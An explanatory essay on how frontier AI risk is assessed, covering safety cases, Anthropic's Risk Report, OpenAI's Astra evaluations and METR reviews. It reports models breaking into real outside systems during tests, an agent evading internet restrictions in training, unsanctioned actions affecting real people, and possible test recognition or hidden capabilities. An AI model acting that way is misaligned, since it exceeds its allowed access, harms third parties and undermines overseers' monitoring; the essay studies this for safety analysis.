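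Benchmarks also stop being useful as AI improves. In February 2025, a leading model solved about 20 percent of the tasks in Cybench, and by October the best score was 55 to 60 percent. Once models solve every task, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that barely solves the hardest one from a model that is far better than any human hacker. The analysts then have to find harder tests and ask the experts again, which takes up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. If a developer releases a new model every few months, its risk estimate may still describe the previous one.

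## What does a written safety argument contain?

Even with a risk estimate, someone has to argue that the analysis is good enough and the risk acceptable before a model is released. In several dangerous industries, the company responsible for a system sets out this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment, supported by evidence. The stated use is essential because an argument that a chatbot is safe for vetted hospital staff doesn't show that the company can safely publish the model's weights.

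Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations for offshore oil and gas followed in 1992, four years after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. British railways and the armed forces adopted safety cases too.

These regimes shift the burden of proof to the operator. Under detailed safety rules, an operator that follows every rule has done its duty, and a worried inspector has to find a breach. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and has to show that its choice is good enough. An operator that can't show that a fire is unlikely has failed, even if the inspector can't show that one is likely. This suits complicated equipment, which the operator usually understands better than the inspector.

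AI companies have taken up the idea of safety cases since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their frameworks, and the EU's Model Report serves a similar purpose.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish three arguments a developer can make about a harmful act:

- Inability: the model can't do it, even without safeguards.
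- Control: the model can't do it while the safeguards are in place.
- Trustworthiness: the model may be able to do it, but it behaves well consistently enough that it won't.

The developer could argue that the phishing chatbot's messages are too clumsy to fool anyone, that filters and account bans keep fraudsters from getting usable messages, or that the model refuses to write them. The last two arguments, control and trustworthiness, overlap here because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and count those refusals as safeguards.

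An argument from inability applies in the most situations, because if a model lacks a dangerous skill, it hardly matters who uses the model or whether someone steals it. An argument from control holds only where the safeguards are running, so it fails for stolen or published weights. An argument from trustworthiness matters most for what a model does without anyone asking, but a fraudster may trick a well-behaved model and a thief can retrain it. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood of the three arguments, and developers mostly relied on it in 2024.

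### A cyber safety case as a tree

Goemans and colleagues provide a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Nobody can directly test a claim as broad as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The developer can split a claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack, or replace it with one that is easier to check. For example, "the model can't find security flaws" might become "the model failed this set of flaw-finding tests". Each step needs its own justification, because the parts may not cover the whole claim and the tests may not resemble real attacks.

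Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence a defeater. In simplified form, the tree and its defeaters look like this:

- Top claim: the model, released in a stated way, poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Claim 1: it poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence is monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. *Defeaters: an attack does its damage before anyone reacts, or the company is reluctant to withdraw its product.*
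  - Claim 2: it poses no unacceptable risk of known kinds of attack.
    - Claim 2a: the developer has chosen the right scenarios. The evidence is review by outside specialists. *Defeater: some attack methods are secret for reasons of national security.*
    - Claim 2b: the model gives too little help in each scenario. For example, it can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
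      - The test tasks and pass marks are good stand-ins for the real attack. The evidence is experiments with people of each skill level, and expert opinion. *Defeaters: the developer picks tasks that its model does badly, or separate skills are more dangerous in combination than their scores suggest.*
      - The model stayed below the pass mark. The evidence is the test results and an independent review. *Defeater: someone made a mistake in running or reading the tests.*
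      - The testers brought out the model's full ability. The evidence is records of their efforts and the results of giving the model extra training on the tasks. *Defeaters: attackers have better tools or data than the testers, or the model hides what it can do.*

Suppose the tests are 40 hacking puzzles. Using only a search engine, non-experts solve 6 and apprentices solve 16. Non-experts with the model solve 10, so the claim that it doesn't bring them up to the apprentices' level holds. A year later, hackers find a better way to connect the model to their tools, and non-experts using this method solve 17. The claim is now false, although the model itself hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues would guard against this by setting a cautious threshold. If the developer had set it at 9 puzzles, the model would have failed at the start.

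They also ask developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a hard one. This is a reasonable rule for people, but AI models often do well at tasks people find hard and badly at ones they find easy. A model might be useless at guiding a beginner through a simple break-in and still find a flaw in computer code that most experts would miss. Developers would be wise to test some hard scenarios as well.

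Claim 1 is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so the evidence is about how well the developer would react to one. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument for why monitoring would be enough. Monitoring clearly wouldn't be enough for a model with published weights, because the developer can't take downloaded copies offline.

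### How an inability argument expires

An inability argument usually fails because the next model is more capable, though better tools can also defeat it for a model already in use. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. That was enough to end OpenAI's inability argument for cyberattacks, because such an argument requires the developer to rule out the dangerous ability.

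A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that Astra is the company's first model to meet this threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process.

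Outside tests were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in one set, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI could still argue that Astra can't solve Elite challenges, but that wouldn't protect anyone from the attacks it can carry out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6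 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it to last much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show how often Astra would succeed against a real company. But switching off the safeguards is the right way to test a claim of inability, which should hold without them. The speed of the change is also a reason to be cautious about relying on such a claim, since a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

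### What the argument rests on afterwards

OpenAI decided it could release Astra because the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It considered harm from malicious users and from unauthorised actions by the model itself. A safety case for Astra therefore has to use a control argument for malicious users, and both trustworthiness and control arguments for unauthorised actions.

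OpenAI defends against malicious users by combining the model's own refusals with filters, account monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests designed to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time. The other layers would still have to catch that person, so the most relevant evidence would come from skilled testers who attack all the layers together and keep trying. OpenAI needs a separate argument for vetted users with fuller access, and that argument depends more on how well the company has checked them.

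Evidence about the model's own behaviour is harder to interpret. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, the company built a test based on the incident, in which models received very hard tasks and the surrounding security systems contained tempting targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But even 300 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 100, which is far too high for a model that carries out millions of tasks. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI therefore adds monitoring that can stop suspicious actions.

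This second danger begins before release. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and restarted a large run only once new safety requirements were in place. A safety argument that starts at the launch date would not cover that period.

Once the inability argument no longer holds, theft of the weights also matters more, so the safety case needs a branch showing that theft is unlikely. A developer could leave that branch out when a stolen model would not have been dangerous.

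### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry of 2009, blamed the safety case in part for the loss. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

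*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes what went wrong with the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft. The military paid the manufacturers to write it. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the one that later proved fatal, still needed work. Many people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

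Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was itself adequate. The Illinois audits of AI developers could have the same weakness, because they mostly check a developer against its own framework.

However, the Nimrod review also supports safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports its finding that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted them to be shorter, written with the people who operate the equipment, and revised throughout its life. AI developers usually write their own arguments, which avoids one of the Nimrod's problems, but they are more exposed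 to the assumption that a product is safe because nothing terrible has happened yet. A good record with earlier models is weak evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

### Confirmation bias

A team whose job is to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raised this objection in the working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, though other researchers date it to 2011). In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised her concern that the bias can spread to regulators, who read a persuasive case and start to think like its writers when they should be challenging them.

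Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from confirmation bias too. One possible answer is that aviation has other protections, including fixed design rules and decades of accident records that expose bad approvals. Frontier AI has much less of either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject as false some objections to safety cases, such as the claim that companies write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

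Listing defeaters helps a little, although a biased team may list only those it can answer. It would be better for a second team to argue that the model is dangerous. Some AI researchers have proposed that regulators read such a "risk case" beside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object to the term because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. Their point about the history is fair, but it isn't a reason to do without the second team.

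### Have AI researchers copied the wrong part?

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without the engineering behind it. In other industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Most people who write AI safety cases concentrate on release, and argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because of thousands of design decisions, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

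Their alternative is a tree that starts from hazards, such as help with biological weapons, and for each one gives evidence from development, release and later use. For instance, it would record both whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data and whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests. Someone in the company would also take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

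The criticism is largely right, and Astra is a good example of why. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the safety argument depends on how the developer trained and secured it, and tests at release can't supply all of that evidence. In AI researchers' defence, Goemans and colleagues say that their template is for release decisions and doesn't guarantee safety, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) doesn't claim that its sketch would be sufficient even for models of the near future. Engineers can also predict fairly well how a thicker wing will behave, while developers are less able to predict how a change in training will affect a model, so AI safety cases will have to rely on testing more than aviation does.

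### Can a risk be "very low" without a number?

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that critics have also faulted safety cases for handling uncertainty badly. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and they define acceptable risk in words because they think a number would suggest false precision. They suggest that later versions could attach a probability to each claim.

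A qualitative argument can be enough when it rules out a route to harm, as a sound inability argument does. It can also support the claim that a company has done everything reasonably practicable. Feakins and colleagues recommend this claim for catastrophes too severe to measure, but a large risk can remain even after a company takes every practicable measure.

"Very low" is a claim about size, and it needs at least a rough number. Take the five lowest claims in the cyber tree, and suppose the developer is 95 percent sure of each. If they are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one is false. A false claim doesn't mean that a disaster will follow, so suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack would then be 1 in 1,000:

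*23% × 1 in 1,000 = about 1 in 4,400 per year*

That is more than 100 times the example limit of 2 in a million, even if the risk is zero whenever all five claims are true. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be 99.8 percent sure that all five are true. The inputs here are invented, and a developer's own would be uncertain too, but the example shows how five claims that each seem well supported can leave a risk that few people would call very low.

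A developer could make the argument in words but put a number on its conclusion, such as "less than 1 in 10,000 a year", and state its rough confidence in each claim. If it can't give even a range, it may be justified in saying that it looked hard and found no likely route to disaster, but it hasn't shown that the risk is very low.

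## How well do published AI risk reports stand up?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: a model might act against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting (misalignment), AI might speed up research beyond anyone's control, or a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

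The analysis covers models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. It leaves out cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code would require it to cover. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd to omit cyberattacks but welcomes the decision to assess absolute risk as well as the risk Anthropic's models add to that from other companies' models.

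### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and if a reasonable, fully informed person would object to it, for example because it is unethical or illegal. Honest mistakes, such as sloppy code, don't count. The total risk is the catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects from misaligned computations after its safeguards have acted:

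*total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + deliberately engineered risk*

Covered risk comes from unintended misalignment that does damage by one of eight routes. For example, a model might quietly do poor work on safety research, plant weaknesses in code, copy itself to outside computers, or interfere with decisions in a major government. Uncovered risk comes from unintended misalignment that does damage in any other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI model introduced on purpose.

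Anthropic then divides covered risk according to what it knows. Some misalignment is known, because staff have seen examples. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting behaviour across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind:

*risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated*

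The phishing formula multiplies numbers in the same way, but Anthropic fills in this one with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

There is no rule for multiplying verbal ratings such as "high" and "low". For known misalignment, with expected harm treated as a fraction of a full catastrophe, the calculation multiplies one "high" rating by two "low" ratings. If "high" means 90 percent and "low" means 10 percent, the product is 0.9 percent. If "low" means 1 percent, the product is 0.009 percent, a hundred times smaller. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and concludes that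 the final rating is partly a matter of feel.

Anthropic says less about the other two parts of the total. It considers uncovered risk low because its staff searched carefully and found no other likely routes. It considers engineered risk low because tampering with a model unnoticed would be difficult and few people would have a motive.

### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1 in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks the company relies on. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. For example, the company has seen no severe, pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, but that is reassuring only if staff would have noticed any.

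The evidence for Claim 1 comes mainly from tests, in which the models do badly at skills such as solving a problem without writing out the reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence, because a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise a test. Anthropic lists among its limitations that the models may be better at avoiding oversight, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

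An invented example shows how much can depend on one claim. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1 percent chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment. There is then a 10 percent chance that this would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 30 percent chance that nobody would intervene in time:

*1% × 10% × 30% = 3 in 10,000*

If Claim 1 is false, a clean record is much weaker evidence and staff are less likely to catch the problem. Suppose the first figure is then 10 percent and the last is 90 percent:

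*10% × 10% × 90% = 90 in 10,000*

An analyst who is 90 percent sure of Claim 1 should combine the two cases:

*0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 90 = 11.7 in 10,000*

This is about four times the estimate that assumes Claim 1 is true, and over three-quarters of it comes from the case in which the claim is false. If Claim 1 were false, several protections would fail at once, just as both reactor pumps would fail if they lost their shared power supply. Rating each factor separately doesn't show this shared dependence.

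Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misaligned model also depends on whether failures to detect separate attempts are linked. The company reasons that a model would probably attempt a harmful act several times, that its monitoring would cover many of the attempts and detect at least one, and that staff would then step in. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of detection, ten attempts would give a 97 percent chance of detecting at least one. But if the monitoring misses one attempt because it doesn't recognise that kind of act, it will probably miss the other nine too.

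Anthropic is less confident about unknown pervasive misalignment, which it thinks it is only "somewhat likely" to mitigate. Mowshowitz rejects even that estimate. He argues that if misalignment affected most of a model's behaviour unnoticed, Anthropic's understanding of its models would already be badly flawed, and it would be unlikely to have the right safeguard in place.

### Why "very low" became "low"

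In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". A report from around April kept the rating at very low, though Anthropic considered the risk higher than for its previous models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

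Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

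The lack of concealment is consistent with Claim 1, but it makes the slow discovery more worrying. Anthropic found three of the incidents only when it reviewed about 141,000 past transcripts, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. That review missed a batch of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth break-in there, from January. They then ran a first scan of about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely, and found no other incident as serious. This wider search is good evidence that the records contain no more break-ins of this kind, but weaker evidence that staff would notice the next one in time to prevent harm.

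The August rating also came before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI published its findings on 4 August, ten days before the Risk Report, but Anthropic's assessment did not appear until October. When Anthropic claimed in August that known misalignment would do little harm, it had therefore not fully reviewed what was already known.

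A "very low" rating for total risk would have been hard to defend even without these incidents, because Anthropic rates engineered risk alone as low, and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz makes this point and leans towards "medium".

Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company's biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. An estimate of residual risk has to account for cases where a safeguard isn't running, however well it performs in tests. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap in filtering from the February report, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information.

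### Is the breakdown any use?

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's equations an "accounting identity". They can't be wrong, because total harm must equal the sum of its parts, and any misalignment must be either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent. But nobody knows how to measure the probability of unobserved kinds of misalignment, or the harm they would do. The equations could therefore make a series of judgements look more like a calculation than it is.

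Much the same is true of the phishing formula and the reactor's event tree. These are useful because analysts have some data for the factors, such as counts of pump failures. Anthropic has far less data, but its breakdown still helps critics to be specific. Mowshowitz largely accepts the claims about known misalignment and unknown pervasive misalignment, finds the arguments about context-dependent misalignment weak, and rejects the claim that the list of routes is sufficient. Anthropic can learn much more from this about where to improve its evidence than from a general complaint that "low" is too optimistic.

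Anthropic could make the breakdown more useful by giving each factor a rough range, as the experts in the ransomware study did. Readers could then test whether the conclusion still holds if Claim 1 is wrong.

A range would not make up for a route missing from the list. Anthropic prepared a response to each of its eight routes, so its confidence about those eight is little evidence of how it would handle a route it hadn't considered. Mowshowitz compares this to machine learning, where researchers judge a model on examples they held back during training.

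OpenAI's experience suggests that the concern is practical. According to Mowshowitz, most of the harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was a side effect of what its models were trying to do. Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm, so an analysis of the eight routes could be right about each and still miss an accident like OpenAI's.

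### METR agrees with the rating but not the case for it

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of Anthropic's analysis. METR's best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

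That last doubt affects how much anyone should learn from a rating of "low". Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic would report "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low. If it would report "low" only 5 percent of the time when the risk is high, the rating should cut the reader's estimate to about 0.6 percent. If it would report "low" 60 percent of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall only to about 7 percent.

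METR agrees because it thinks the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic similarly argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause one. If that is the strongest part of the case, Anthropic can't apply the rating to its next model without new evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Examples in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

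METR had twice agreed with Anthropic's ratings before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supported the company's first report of this kind. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. The second review relied partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. At the time, nobody knew that an early version of the model had broken into a real system during a test in January.

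### A threshold that Anthropic hadn't met, and then had

If AI automates enough of AI research, progress could become too fast to manage. In February, Anthropic rated this risk very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. The model already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR concluded that this evidence didn't adequately support the rating. In May, METR published its original review and an updated one that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

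By August, Anthropic had a more informative test, which measured how often a model could find the underlying cause of problems its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 succeeded 50.3 percent of the time and Model 2 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Readers can track how far models are from that score from one report to the next, which they can't do with the misalignment ratings.

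The company's formal threshold is reached when AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic regards this as an early warning, because the outcome it fears most is automated research that multiplies effective progress at least a thousandfold within a year. In August it said that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

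Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since its previous report. Mowshowitz finds the new version harder to follow but acceptable, and is more concerned about a change to the threshold for novel biological weapons. A model now meets that threshold only if it can substitute for scarce human experts, so a model that made such weapons easier to develop in some other way would not meet it.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR had access to a private version of the August report and to other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and it thought the report had understated how much progress was accelerating. Anthropic's public conclusion was therefore firmer than METR thought the evidence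 justified.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Help from AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

Even this estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the answer can change with a small difference in the pace without AI, which is uncertain. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 70 percent of the increase. If AI wasn't helping in the earlier period, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.7, which is less than a doubling. But if AI was already adding 0.15 in that period, the pace without it was 0.85, and AI now adds 0.85, exactly enough to double it.

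Outsiders can't check that baseline properly. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since faster competitors could add to the risk the report describes. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

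In August, Anthropic's published assessment was that it had not met the threshold. Within three months, on 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so the company wasn't conceding that its August assessment had been wrong.

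The change matters because Anthropic had planned to have certain protections in place by the time it reached the threshold. These included unusually strong security against theft and comprehensive logs of all critical AI development. Based on the August report, Mowshowitz judged that the company wasn't close to completing all of them, and that they wouldn't be enough even if completed.

### Comparing companies

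OpenAI's September assessment of GPT-6 Astra relies on safeguards and supports its conclusion with measured results, such as the model's refusal rate. An analyst can put a refusal rate into a risk model, but not a rating like "somewhat low". However, OpenAI concludes only that the safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently", which is as hard to compare with a risk limit as "low" is.

Anthropic's breakdown shows more clearly which claims the conclusion depends on. A report that combined the two approaches would be better than either. It would give measured results for each safeguard and explain how much its conclusion depends on them. The different conclusions don't show which company's models are safer, because OpenAI was deciding whether to release one model, while Anthropic was rating the risk from models it already used.

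Companies are easier to compare when they undergo the same assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of misalignment risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed all four companies over the same four weeks. It said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in November show that outsiders can't always count on such openness.

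### What twelve frameworks promise

A company's risk reports depend heavily on its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

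The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. The overall result was 54 percent. It varied considerably between the four parts of risk management:

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
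| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors, for instance by appointing an executive responsible for risk. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the combined best practices reach only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, but that methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still need to be developed.

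Risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that a company will accept, is one of the weakest areas, with every company scoring below 25 percent. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Ideally, a framework would state a tolerance and pair each warning sign with a required standard for safeguards. For example, if a model could help a novice complete a certain share of an attack, its filters would have to stop a certain share of attempts. A risk model would show why meeting that standard kept the remaining risk within the tolerance.

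Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. The same gap appears in the dispute over Anthropic's eight routes. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can't tell in advance what a company would do or show afterwards that it broke a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present in writing, not its quality or whether the company kept it, so the scores shouldn't be read as grades for safety. A careful company with a brief framework could score lower than a careless one that promised more. The criteria also follow the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, some of whom helped with the scoring, so a low score partly reflects a company's disagreement with that approach. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that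 scoring involves judgement, and they published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores so that others can challenge them.

A company may reasonably argue that nuclear standards don't suit AI, but it has a weaker excuse for omitting a practice that a competitor already follows. The gap between 18 and 54 percent therefore represents improvements that companies could have made in 2025 without any new science.

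Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments less specific or less demanding without clearly explaining why. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a more recent dispute over version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Nathan Calvin objected that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, a reviewer could find Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, as METR did, and no commitment would require the company to pause.

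## What can be analysed before a model is trained?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports assess models that already exist. A developer deciding whether to start a training run has no model to test yet, but it can't safely postpone the analysis until the model is finished, because training can cause harm too. Most frontier models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing and running code, and training rewards outputs that score well. A model in this second stage already takes actions, and it can do damage if it escapes the computers meant to contain it. In September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

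### What a developer knows in advance

Developers can easily establish how much computing power a training run will use, because they have to reserve it. The EU and the US states use this figure to decide which models their laws cover. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws assume more capable models will come from more pretraining, while companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. The figure also doesn't account for improvements in technique. If engineers learn to get the same result with half the computing, a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model that would previously have needed twice as many. Planned computing power is therefore a reasonable way to choose which runs need an analysis, but it is a poor measure of the risk.

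A developer can also train several small models and extend the trend in their results to a larger one. The usual measure is loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times as much computing as the one before, have losses of 0.90, 0.855 and 0.812. Each step cut the loss by 5 percent, so another tenfold increase should bring it to about 0.77. These forecasts work well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

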